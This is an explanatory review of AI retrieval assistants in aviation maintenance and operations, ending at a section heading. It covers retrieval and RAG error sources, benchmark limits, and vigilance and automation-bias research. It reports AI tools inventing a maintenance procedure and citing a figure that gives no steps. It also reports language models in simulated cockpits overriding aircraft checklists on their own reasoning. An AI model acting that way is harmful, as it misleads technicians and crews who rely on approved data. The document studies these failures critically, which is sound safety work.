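# AI information retrieval in aviation work: handoff, vigilance and verification

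## Looking up information in aviation work and the AI tools that now do it

Pilots, maintenance technicians, flight dispatchers and air traffic controllers do much of their work from documents such as checklists, maintenance manuals, notices, charts and regulations. AI tools now do part of the work of finding the right passage. A retrieval assistant is an AI tool that searches a set of documents for passages and shows, ranks or summarises them in reply to a question. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages. The person who asked still has to act on the answer, so whether they check it affects safety. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people check autopilots, alarms and other cockpit automation, but studies of AI retrieval in aviation are few and small.

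The lookups differ most in how much time the person has. A pilot with an engine fire has seconds or minutes to work through an emergency checklist, and crews memorize the first steps of the most urgent checklists because there is no time to look them up. Before departure, the same pilot reads the NOTAMs (originally "notices to airmen") for the route, which are short coded messages about problems such as closed runways and broken navigation aids. Most of them turn out not to matter. A dispatcher, who plans flights and follows them from the ground, reads the same notices along with weather and aircraft limits, often for several flights at once. Controllers know their everyday procedures and use reference material for unusual cases, while the traffic keeps moving. A technician usually has longer, but must finish before the next departure. The TATEM project, an EU-funded maintenance research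 programme from 2003 to 2008, surveyed operators and heard complaints of unrealistic pressure on night shifts to have aircraft ready for early morning slots.

### Approved data and effectivity

A technician on such a shift might have to change a brake valve on an airliner due out at six. The job starts in the aircraft maintenance manual. Manuals follow a numbering scheme from the Air Transport Association (ATA), an airline trade body, so landing gear is always chapter 32 and flight controls are always chapter 27, whoever built the aircraft. Finding the right task within a chapter is harder. In *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul), Jo (2026) traces the route to one brake task through five levels and more than fifty branches. Jo also notes that "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal" sit in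 different branches despite having almost the same name. Some parts could plausibly belong in either of two chapters. *Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report* (Chaparro, Groff and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of fuel tanks, which are inside the wings. A part may appear in a diagram in the fuel chapter when only the wing chapter covers its maintenance.

Aviation staff must work from approved data, meaning the current official manuals and procedures, even if another source describes the job well. Jo notes that technicians have to read the certified manual itself, not a reworded version with exactly the same meaning.

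The technician also has to establish a procedure's effectivity, meaning the particular aircraft, by serial number or configuration, to which it applies. Two aircraft of the same model can differ because the manufacturer improves parts during production, suppliers go out of business, and operators modify aircraft already in service. A genuine, current and clearly written passage can therefore be wrong for the aircraft being worked on, so the technician checks the tail number against lists of parts and modifications before starting.

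### How long people search, and how well

Jo opens with the claim that technicians spend up to 30% of their working time searching manuals, calls this a documented bottleneck, and cites TATEM's closing summary. That summary does call technical documentation a "major weakness", complex and slow to use, but the percentage comes from the statement of objectives in the project's funding application. The application was filed under a 2002 call for proposals, and the statement is still on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. It reads "it is estimated" that line mechanics, who service aircraft between flights, spend 30% of their time trying to get at information to diagnose and fix failures, and it gives no source or method for the estimate. A later CORDIS summary, *How healthy is your airplane?*, drops the "estimated" and presents the figure as a fact. Jo's version also mentions only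 "manuals", where the application had the broader "information to diagnose and rectify failures".

The other figures are also less reliable than they look. Chaparro and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), collected 377 questionnaires and interviewed staff at three maintenance sites. Most of the technicians they asked guessed that search could take up to 50% of their time, depending on the job. A page later, the same report gives 50% as the time spent on effectivity alone. Jo asked ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline how long an ordinary lookup takes them, and their answers averaged about 6 minutes now and 15 minutes when they were juniors. None of these numbers comes from timing technicians at work. It is reasonable to believe that search takes up a good deal of a technician's shift, but the 30% figure is too weak to support a business case.

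Looking up information can be slow, and people also search badly or skip the search. Chaparro and colleagues cite an analysis of incident reports in which documents and procedures played a part in 60% of maintenance incidents from 1986 to 1992 and 45% in 1996 and 1997. Wrong data in the manual explained only a small number of those cases. More often the technician had not consulted the information, had misunderstood it, or had chosen to use another method. In their own survey, 64% of technicians said a confusing procedure had led them to find their own way of doing the job, and 20% said unclear documentation had led them to assemble a component incorrectly. Manuals have changed since then, and 68% of these technicians already preferred electronic ones, mainly because they were faster to search. But problems with technical documentation persisted, and the FAA devoted its 2012 maintenance workshop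 to them.

### San Francisco, July 2017

The problem also occurs in the cockpit. Shortly before midnight on July 7, 2017, a controller cleared Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320 with 140 people aboard, to land on runway 28R at San Francisco. The crew instead lined up with the parallel taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The pilots broke off the landing late. The aircraft descended to about 60 feet above the ground and passed over the second airliner in the queue before starting to climb.

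*Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, says the crew was sent notice twice that the airport had closed the parallel runway, 28L, for the night. The notice was on page 8 of the 27-page flight release, the package a crew receives before departure, in bold type with a red "NEW" beside it. It was sent again in flight, in an airport information message of 14 unbroken lines of capitals, where it ran from the end of line 8 to the beginning of line 9. The first officer could not recall reading the notice in the flight release. The captain said he had seen it, but he flew as though both runways were open. Expecting two lit runways, he mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R.

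The NTSB concluded that the way both documents presented the closure did not convey its importance or help the crew remember it. People remember the first and last items in a list better than the middle ones, and the closure was in the middle both times. The investigators also found several reports from other crews who had strayed from their assigned altitude or track and blamed the layout of such messages.

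The crew also had problems that better presentation would not have fixed. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours. The first officer had not tuned the instrument landing system, which would have shown that the aircraft was off to one side, and the captain had not caught the omission. Another lookup made matters worse. Late in the approach, the captain asked for the runway heading to be set, and the first officer was head-down finding it while the aircraft lined up with the taxiway. Anyone introducing a new tool might also note that the first officer used to circle important items on the paper release, and the tablets that had recently replaced it had no way to do that.

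The fair comparison for a retrieval assistant is a tired person searching 27 pages, or a technician who asks a colleague because the manual is confusing. A tool that is sometimes wrong can still do better than that. But it can also make errors that the old search did not, and it can take away small habits, like circling items with a pen, that helped people check what they found.

### Tools in use or on trial in late 2026

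Delta Air Lines' maintenance division already uses AI to help technicians search for information, according to Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO* (2026). Alice Belcher, who heads predictive engineering and innovation there, said it helps people get more quickly to information they were frustrated not to find. The only time saving she mentioned was a goal for warranty specialists rather than technicians. By Delta's own figures, these specialists had spent 80% of their time finding information and 20% negotiating, and the airline is trying to reverse the split. In the same article, Ryan Kee of the regional airline CommuteAir asked how staff would recognise wrong information if they had only ever been given the tool's answer.

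Under a partnership contract with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Lufthansa Group has been investigating a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model (EASA, 2025). Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. Aviation Week's headline, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026), indicates that manuals come early in the plan.

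Jo's prototype is the hangar tool described in the most detail in print, and its design is cautious. The system matches a technician's question against chapter and task titles and selects 50 candidates. A language model then sorts them and can return only a list of index numbers. The technician sees the top ten and opens the chosen task in the manual, so they never receive a procedure written by the model.

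In a trial with the ten Korean technicians, the right task appeared in the top ten results in 179 of 197 searches. A search took 18 seconds on average, which Jo compares with the remembered 6 to 15 minutes to report a saving of more than 95%. That comparison favours the tool, because the 18 seconds were measured in a laboratory with a mock viewer, while the longer times were recalled from ordinary work. The participants had also read the official task title beforehand, because the exercise was to rephrase it, so they could recognise the right result in a way that a technician tracing a fault often cannot. The prototype does not account for the aircraft's configuration, so the technician has to check effectivity without its help. In 2002 Chaparro and colleagues had already suggested linking the registration number to a database of parts and modifications.

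The flight-planning company Jeppesen ForeFlight launched ClearNOTAMs in July 2026. It turns coded notices into plain-language summaries and keeps the originals available, AVweb reported. A product like this might have made a runway closure in the middle of a list easier to notice. However, the captain at San Francisco forgot the closure, and a summary helps with that only if the crew reads it near the time they need it.

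Cockpit assistants are further off. EASA lists two European research projects on digital assistants, JARVIS, led by Collins, and DARWIN, led by Honeywell. In private flying, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI products in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, but the best-known products do jobs other than looking up information. Merlin Pilot acts as a virtual safety pilot, and PilotEye uses a camera to watch for hazards. On the ground, Jeppesen ForeFlight introduced AI agents for airline operations in October 2026, including one that evaluates possible responses when aircraft or crews are out of place. The company says the software makes recommendations for people to decide on, and it expects a broader rollout early in 2027.

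Much of aviation's current use of AI is in safety offices rather than at the point of work. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which reports on a meeting of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels, lists safety reporting, occurrence analysis and training among the established uses. It warns that language models can produce incorrect or misleading output, and suggests first running a new tool alongside the existing process so staff can compare the two.

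### Four stages of automation, and some terms

These products take over different parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide what a machine can do for a person into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. For the brake valve, fetching candidate tasks from the manual is acquisition, ranking or summarising them is analysis, settling which procedure applies to this aircraft is the decision, and taking the valve off is the action. Retrieval assistants belong to the first two stages, and the airline operations agent extends into the third. A retrieval assistant can also easily move into the third stage without anyone noticing. If it gives a single fluent answer instead of showing ten tasks, it has in practice made the choice, unless the technician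 looks for alternatives.

Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Researchers have named several of these changes, and the brake valve example will illustrate them.

The technician types a question, perhaps without the tail number, and the assistant returns a list with one task at the top. The question and the answer are both handoffs. A handoff is the passing of a task, with the information needed to do it, between a person and a tool or between two people. Verification means comparing the tool's answer with the approved data or another independent source before acting on it. In this case, the technician opens the official manual and checks that the task is for the brake valve, not the brake shuttle valve, and that it covers this aircraft.

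Even if the assistant is nearly always right, the technician may miss its occasional errors. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches for them. A technician affected by it might catch a wrong task early in a long run of checking but miss a similar one hours later. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, as when a technician with three other jobs waiting stops checking effectivity. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is using a tool's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, as when the technician accepts the first task on the list without reading the second.

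## How a retrieval assistant builds an answer and where errors enter

Whether a technician can safely accept the first answer depends on how the tool produced it. In *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe a retrieval assistant they built for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a four-seat light aircraft. Among other questions, they asked it how to remove the VHF antenna, which serves the voice radios.

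The manual's procedure, on page 337 of the PDF, has three steps: set the MASTER switch to off, remove four screws and washers, and pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable. The tool gave a fluent five-step answer that began with disconnecting the cable and left out the master switch. The search had missed page 337 and fetched page 338, which has only a diagram of the antenna. The language model made up a procedure from that diagram.

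An experienced technician might notice the odd order, since the manual has the cable coming off last. The missing switch is harder to notice because the answer looks complete without it.

### Splitting the manual into passages

Before anyone can ask a question, the developers have to split the manual into passages that the tool can search. Ha and colleagues treated each of the 961 pages as one passage and stored it as an image. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) split European drone regulations by hand, with one passage for each article or item of guidance. They did this because automatic splitting can break up a rule or run two together.

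Splitting the text by page caused a failure in the Cessna tool. The instructions for the GIA 63, an avionics unit, start on page 333, break off for two figures and resume on page 336 with a caution about installing it. The tool found page 333 but not page 336, because it had no record that the two belonged together. The test question asked for the caution, so its absence would have been obvious. A technician who asked only how to install the unit could get a procedure that looked complete but lacked the caution, and would notice the omission only if they already knew about the caution.

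Cutting a manual into passages can also separate a procedure from its effectivity, the list of aircraft it applies to. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025), a study of RAG on general documents, gives an example about typhoons. The passage with the answer said "the country" without naming the Philippines, so the system did not retrieve it for a question about the Philippines. The equivalent in a maintenance manual would be a page of steps whose aircraft serial numbers appear only at the start of the section. The tool could then offer steps for a different version of the aircraft. The technician cannot see this from the steps alone, and needs either a statement of effectivity next to the answer or the manual itself.

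Errors can also enter through tables and figures. Immordino and colleagues warn that table-extraction software often loses the links between cells and footnotes. They had a language model rewrite each table as prose, then linked the result to the surrounding sections by hand. They left out figures because they rarely contain requirements in these regulations. Omitting figures would not work for a maintenance manual, because technicians rely on diagrams. A technician will probably notice a missing figure, but can't tell from a torque value alone that its footnote is missing.

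The tool also searches a copy of the manual made on a particular date. Ha and colleagues point out that someone has to process the Cessna manual again whenever the manufacturer revises it. Until then, the tool will keep returning superseded pages, which look just like current ones. The user can notice this only if the tool shows the revision date and the user knows which revision is current. Opening the source may not help if the link leads to the tool's stored copy.

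### Matching the question to a passage

An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Its training gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The same model converts the technician's question into a vector **q**, and the tool scores each passage vector **v** by the cosine of the angle between the two:

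similarity = (**q** · **v**) / (|**q**| |**v**|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The Cessna tool uses a finer version with many vectors per page. For each word or word fragment in the question, it finds the best-matching patch of the page image, then adds up the scores of those matches. This method works poorly for pages with few words. When the question asked for a diagram, the right page came first 47% of the time, compared with 78% for questions about specifications.

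A passage can be similar in meaning to a question and still be the wrong answer. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, tested eight embedding models on multiple-choice questions by having each pick the option closest in meaning to the question. The best model got 32% right. The sample question in the paper has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

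Many tools therefore also run an ordinary keyword search, which is good at matching exact part names, and merge the two lists. Immordino and colleagues give each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and add them up, which favours passages that rank fairly high on both. A passage in third place on both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317, while a passage in first place on one list and tenth on the other gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307.

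A search can also go wrong because the query is vague or names the wrong thing. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes such misdirected searches from sound queries that fail to fetch the evidence. Some tools rewrite the user's question into their own search queries, so the tool can introduce this error too. A technician who types "remove antenna", meaning the VHF antenna, might get a correct procedure for the GPS antenna. This is one of the easier errors to notice without opening the source, as long as the answer names the component.

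### Re-ranking the candidates

The first search has to be fast, so it is rough. A slower model then compares the question with each of the best candidates, perhaps 10 or 50, and reorders them. Jo measured how much this helps, using 49,643 questions about 8,229 Boeing 737 maintenance tasks. The language model GPT-4o wrote the questions, some with deliberate typing errors. Ha and colleagues used 400 questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed.

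| Search method | Right result first | Right result in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, 737 tasks (Jo) | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| Vectors, 737 tasks (Jo) | 60.7% | 85.3% |
| Vectors, then re-ranking by Llama 3.3 70B, 737 tasks (Jo) | 79.2% | 91.6% |
| Page images, Cessna 172 (Ha and colleagues) | 69.0% | 93.4% |

Re-ranking often moved the right task to the top when the vector search had found it but placed it lower. It cannot recover a passage that the vector search missed. The gap between the two columns matters for checking because a user who reads all five results is much more likely to find the right task than one who takes the first.

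### Writing the answer

A RAG tool then sends the best passages to a language model along with the question. Ha and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five pages. Immordino and colleagues gave their model up to ten passages and told it to use only those and to state when the evidence was insufficient. These instructions help, but the model can still misread a passage, leave something out or answer when it should have declined.

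Leung and colleagues estimated how common these failures are. Their system answered 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine, and 832 answers (27%) were wrong. An automatic classifier attributed 229 of the errors to missed passages, 207 to context broken by the splitting and 178 to misreading. It attributed only 34 to invented content, the failure that gets most of the public attention. These counts are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators on the type of error only 40% of the time. But wrong answers fell to 534 when the researchers split the text at sentence boundaries and fetched more passages, which fits the finding that many errors came from missed passages and broken context.

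Another writing error is blending sources, which is hard to notice because each sentence may be true of some aircraft. Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management*, loaded fifty FAA airworthiness directives (mandatory orders to correct unsafe conditions) into a tool that runs without an internet connection. When they asked how to deal with fibreglass insulation catching fire, the answer merged repairs from different directives. The tool recommended protective sleeving and rerouted wires when run on a small portable computer, but reworked or new air ducts when run on a laptop. On average, the directives supported 83% of the statements in the tool's answers. The language model, Llama 3.2 3B, is very small, and a larger one would probably do better.

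### General knowledge against the aircraft's own handbook

When the passages do not contain the answer, a language model may fall back on what it learned in training. This was almost never the main error in Leung and colleagues' test. But their questions depended on details of particular companies and court cases that a model was unlikely to know, whereas models know a lot about flying.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that knowledge by having 12 language models operate the switches of a simulated cockpit in 73 emergency tasks, each repeated three times. The simulated aircraft were a Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper Seminole. The models had no access to the emergency procedures, so the results do not measure retrieval, but they show what a retrieval assistant might fall back on when its search fails.

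The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed the whole task without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of tasks. Across all models, two-thirds of failed runs achieved the critical outcomes, such as shutting down the right engine, but left other required items undone. The models had often performed the missing step in another run of the same task. For GPT-5.6-sol, this was true of 88% of omissions, though there were only 25. A chief pilot who tries an assistant once on each checklist and sees a complete answer therefore has little evidence that the next answer will be complete.

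The models had reasons for some departures from the handbook. In an engine fire, the Seminole's handbook calls for an open cowl flap, which lets air flow through the engine compartment. Three models closed it to starve the fire of air. In an electrical fault on the Cessna, four models left a set of avionics on so the crew could navigate and communicate, although the checklist calls for turning it off. Yuan and colleagues read 557 failed runs by four models and found reasoned departures like these in 39%.

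A stronger model helped less with these mistakes than with others. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks from scenarios where several models shared the same mistaken reasoning, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. This kind of error is hard to catch because a pilot with the same general knowledge will find the answer sensible, and only the handbook for that aircraft shows that it is wrong.

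Language models' general knowledge also varies by aircraft. In a separate part of CAMB, models answered 7,969 multiple-choice maintenance questions without a manual. The best overall, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 68.9%. It got 82% on mechanical questions about the Airbus A320 and 54% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between aircraft may last longer because far more people write about the A320.

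### Attaching the source

Finally, the tool shows where the answer came from. Immordino and colleagues keep an identifier on every passage so that a reviewer can trace each statement to a section and page. This makes verification quicker, but the cited source may not support the answer. The invented antenna procedure, for example, cited Figure 203, a real figure in the manual that shows the parts but gives no steps.

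Citations can also be ambiguous. Figure numbers in the Cessna manual restart in each chapter, so "Figure 201" appears throughout. A technician who sees only that label cannot tell which page the tool used. A page number and a working link would identify the page, but the technician would still have to read it.

### Tools that only rank and open pages

Jo's tool skips the writing step. Its language model only sorts task titles, so it cannot drop a caution, blend two procedures or add general knowledge. If the model returns a malformed list, the tool uses the original vector ranking. The index also goes out of date more slowly because it contains only chapter and task titles, which change less often than the instructions.

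The tool still put the wrong task first for about a fifth of the test questions. Jo found that it confused tasks with nearly identical titles, such as cleaning procedures for different stages of maintenance. But a technician who opens the wrong task sees the manual's own heading, effectivity and warnings, and so can notice the error.

The antenna question shows the difference. After the search failed, the tool wrote a false procedure. If it had just opened page 338, the technician would have seen a diagram of the right antenna, with the real procedure on the page before. *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals* also recommends considering retrieval-first tools as an alternative to language models. These tools leave the technician more to read, which is a real drawback on a night shift, but a small one when the technician has to read the procedure in the official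 manual anyway.

### Lists with a stated coverage rate

A tool can also use conformal prediction to return a set of candidates and show how often such sets contain the right one. Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance*, applied this method to 4,430 defect reports from an FAA database. Their classifier, a simple statistical model rather than a language model, used a short description of each fault to assign the code for the system or component involved. It put the right code first for 50.9% of the test reports and in the top three for 68.3%.

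The researchers set aside a tenth of the reports, about 443, for calibration. In the standard version of the method, the developer gives each calibration report a score, which is higher the worse the classifier rated the correct code, and sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, which here is the 400th of 443. For a new report, the tool lists every code that scores no higher than the cut-off. If new reports are like the calibration reports, the list will contain the right code at least 90% of the time.

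Dela Peña and colleagues aimed for 90% and measured 91.9%. The classifier is the same one that scored 50.9%, and the figure is higher because the lists are longer. If both figures cover the same reports, at least 23% of the lists must have had more than three codes, because the top three contained the right code only 68.3% of the time. A long list is still useful to the technician because it indicates that the classification is uncertain. The system also flags some cases for human review.

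The 90% is an average over all reports, so coverage could be higher for common faults and much lower for rare ones. It also depends on new reports resembling the old ones, and the system performed worse at maintenance stations left out of its training data. A user cannot tell by looking at a list whether it includes the right code.

The same method can help earlier in the process. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to discard irrelevant passages before they reach the language model, while keeping the useful ones at a chosen rate. That rate applies only to the selection of passages, so the model can still misread them.

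### Why a benchmark score is not the error rate in service

Nearly all of these figures come from tests of AI tools without a user, and the questions were easier in some ways than those technicians ask in a hangar. Language models wrote Jo's and Ha's questions from the task titles or the manual, but a technician tracing a fault often starts with a symptom and does not know what the manual calls the part. Every question in the Cessna set also had an answer in the manual, so the test could not show how often the tool invents an answer when the manual has none. The test used a single copy of one manual, so errors from superseded revisions could not occur.

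A search counts as a success under "right result in top five" even if the user would have picked the wrong one of the five. For the written answers, Ha and colleagues report an average of 0.872 on BERTScore, which matches the words of an answer with the most similar words in a reference answer. This measures similarity and should not be read as 87% accuracy. Leaving out a "not" or a switch changes few words but can change the whole job. In their examples, an answer with the correct torque range scored 0.866, while one that left out the reference answer's warning against mixing parts from different fuel nozzles scored 0.870.

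Errors could be more or less common in service than these scores suggest. Real questions may be harder, but technicians can rephrase them, and most lookups may be for routine jobs. *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis* recommends testing such systems under realistic conditions before relying on them. Such tests are needed to estimate the error rate in service.

Even an accurate error rate for the tool doesn't show how many errors its users catch. Suppose one tool gives 7 wrong answers in 100 lookups and its users catch 6 of them, while another gives 3 and its users catch 1. The second tool has the better benchmark score, but twice as many of its errors reach the aircraft.

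## The vigilance decrement and whether it applies to checking answers

A user who has seen fifty correct answers in a row must still notice if the fifty-first is wrong. Psychologists began studying this kind of task in 1943, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Research since then has used clocks, flashing lights, lists of words and simulated radar screens, so its results apply to retrieval assistants only by analogy.

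Mackworth built a laboratory version of the radar operator's job. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, about one a second. About 12 times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump. People watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw one. Detection fell by about 10 to 15% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). This was the first major laboratory evidence of the vigilance decrement.

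Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A manager who introduces a new tool with a reminder to check its answers carefully is relying on the same kind of urging.

### Seeing less or reporting less

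Detections can fall for at least two reasons. The watcher may have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or may still notice something odd but want stronger evidence before pressing the button. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as hits. The hit rate, H, is the share of real signals that the watcher reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the watcher reports by mistake. The function z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Two measures follow:

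d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is how well the watcher can tell signals from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting one. It is positive when the watcher is reluctant to report and negative when the watcher reports readily.

Suppose a dispatcher spends a shift checking AI summaries of NOTAMs against the originals. Early on, the dispatcher questions 90% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the correct ones. By the end, those figures have fallen to 75% and 4%.

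| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Late in the shift | 0.75 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 0.54 |

The dispatcher can still recognise errors almost as well as before but misses more of them, mostly because they have become less willing to raise a query. Clearer text on the screen would do little to help, but a quicker way to query a summary might.

The calculation becomes unreliable when false alarms are very rare, as they usually are in classic vigilance tasks (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). Suppose the dispatcher sees 50 correct summaries early in the shift and 50 late, and queries none of them. Because z(0) has no finite value, researchers often count half a false alarm instead, which makes F 0.01 both times. The same fall in hits then lowers d′ from 3.61 to 3.00, even if the dispatcher has only become more reluctant to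 query summaries.

Klein and Feltmate trace a sixty-year argument over whether people become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them. In the 1960s Broadbent and Gregory found growing reluctance and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss. In 1979 Parasuraman offered a partial explanation, that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

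Thomson and colleagues replied that many of these losses of sensitivity could be artefacts of having too few false alarms to measure. They asked people to watch for words naming four-legged creatures, and gave one group some animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. A comparison of only these words with the targets showed that people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate think this conclusion goes too far if applied to all vigilance tasks. They also describe newer analyses that account for lapses, when the person is not attending at all. In one large dataset, lapses explained what had looked like lost sensitivity.

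Lost sensitivity seems the less likely problem for a technician who compares an answer with the open manual, because the technician does not have to remember the standard and lookups do not arrive every two seconds. A technician who checks the answer against memory is closer to Parasuraman's condition, although lookups are still less frequent.

### Why performance declines

One explanation for the vigilance decrement is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. If so, harder tasks should bring a steeper decline, and people short of sleep should do worse. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies that found both. But nobody has established what the resource is. Chong and Baldwin note in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021) that a demanding task changes local blood flow in the brain by 5% at most and hardly alters the brain's total energy use.

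According to the underload explanation, people get bored with a monotonous task and their minds wander to unrelated thoughts. If so, easy tasks should also produce a decline, stray thoughts should become more common over time, and a more varied task should help. There is evidence for these predictions too. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance fell under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although this result has not always replicated.

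A third group of theories is about motives. People weigh the benefit of continuing to watch against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, and the balance shifts as the task goes on. If so, rewards should help. Chong and Baldwin report that people rewarded for good performance did better and stayed engaged for longer, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards introduced during a watch improved performance only briefly. The motive theories might also explain why Mackworth's exhortations failed, since exhortations gave people nothing new to gain.

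Expectations probably matter too. People often start a session by overestimating how many signals there will be, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies which found that this accounted for much of the growing reluctance to report signals. So someone who trains on examples full of errors, then works with a tool that is nearly always right, should become less willing to report errors even without getting tired or bored.

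These theories overlap, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one of them will explain every case. But the theories imply different remedies for the dispatcher with the NOTAM summaries. A break should help if the problem is depletion, and a more engaging task should help if it is boredom. Neither would help much if the problem is that the dispatcher correctly believes errors are rare.

### Mind wandering while supervising an autopilot

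Aviation studies support part of the boredom explanation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew approaches and answered questions about what they were thinking. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no tasks to perform on the system. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated things rather than planning the rest of the flight.

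The same researchers then ran their own experiment, described in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. During two sessions of about 50 minutes, a prompt on a second screen had them report about every two minutes where their attention had been. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of the reports in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten.

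In one session the autopilot chose the wrong side of an obstacle 7% of the time, and in the other 40%. People trusted the unreliable version less, but their minds did not wander measurably less. The experiment had 16 participants, so it could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that mind wandering is partly separate from complacency about reliable systems.

### Measuring vigilance with EEG

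A sensor might detect a drop in vigilance that the person doesn't notice. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019), Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues used EEG with 14 professional Italian controllers, who supervised simulated Munich traffic in two 45-minute sessions.

In one session, the automation handled nearly everything throughout. In the other, software estimated each controller's vigilance from the EEG every five minutes and reduced the automation when the estimate was low. The controller then had to issue clearances by hand and answer questions about the traffic, and the display highlighted aircraft the controller had not looked at for some time. Between the first and last five minutes, the EEG vigilance index fell by 49.9% with constant automation and by 21.4% with adaptive automation.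 The software classed 60% of the time in the constant session and 39% in the adaptive session as "low vigilance". Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive session.

These figures do not show that controllers caught more problems. The trial did not measure performance, because the automation left almost nothing to score. The basis for the index is also weak. The software was trained to recognise low vigilance from a dull 15-minute session, with the first five minutes labelled as high vigilance and the last five as low. A low score therefore means that a controller's EEG resembles EEG from the end of such a session. Giving controllers clearances to issue would probably raise the score whether or not it made them better at spotting conflicts.

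Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a session in which the automation level changed at random, so nobody can tell whether the EEG was useful or whether any regular return to manual work would have done as well. Four of the ten authors worked for BrainSigns, a company in Rome, and are named on the patent for the classifying algorithm.

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same company, draws on the same controller sessions, so its controller results are not independent support. It reports up to 84% accuracy in telling high from low vigilance in ten of the controllers, again with labels based on elapsed time. The researchers also tested 13 students on a reaction-time task, which did measure performance. The students slowed down between the first and ninth minutes. But the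 correlation between the EEG index and reaction time was only −0.24, so the index accounted for about 6% of the variation, far too little for a supervisor to use it to decide which controller needs a break.

### Waiting compared with time on task

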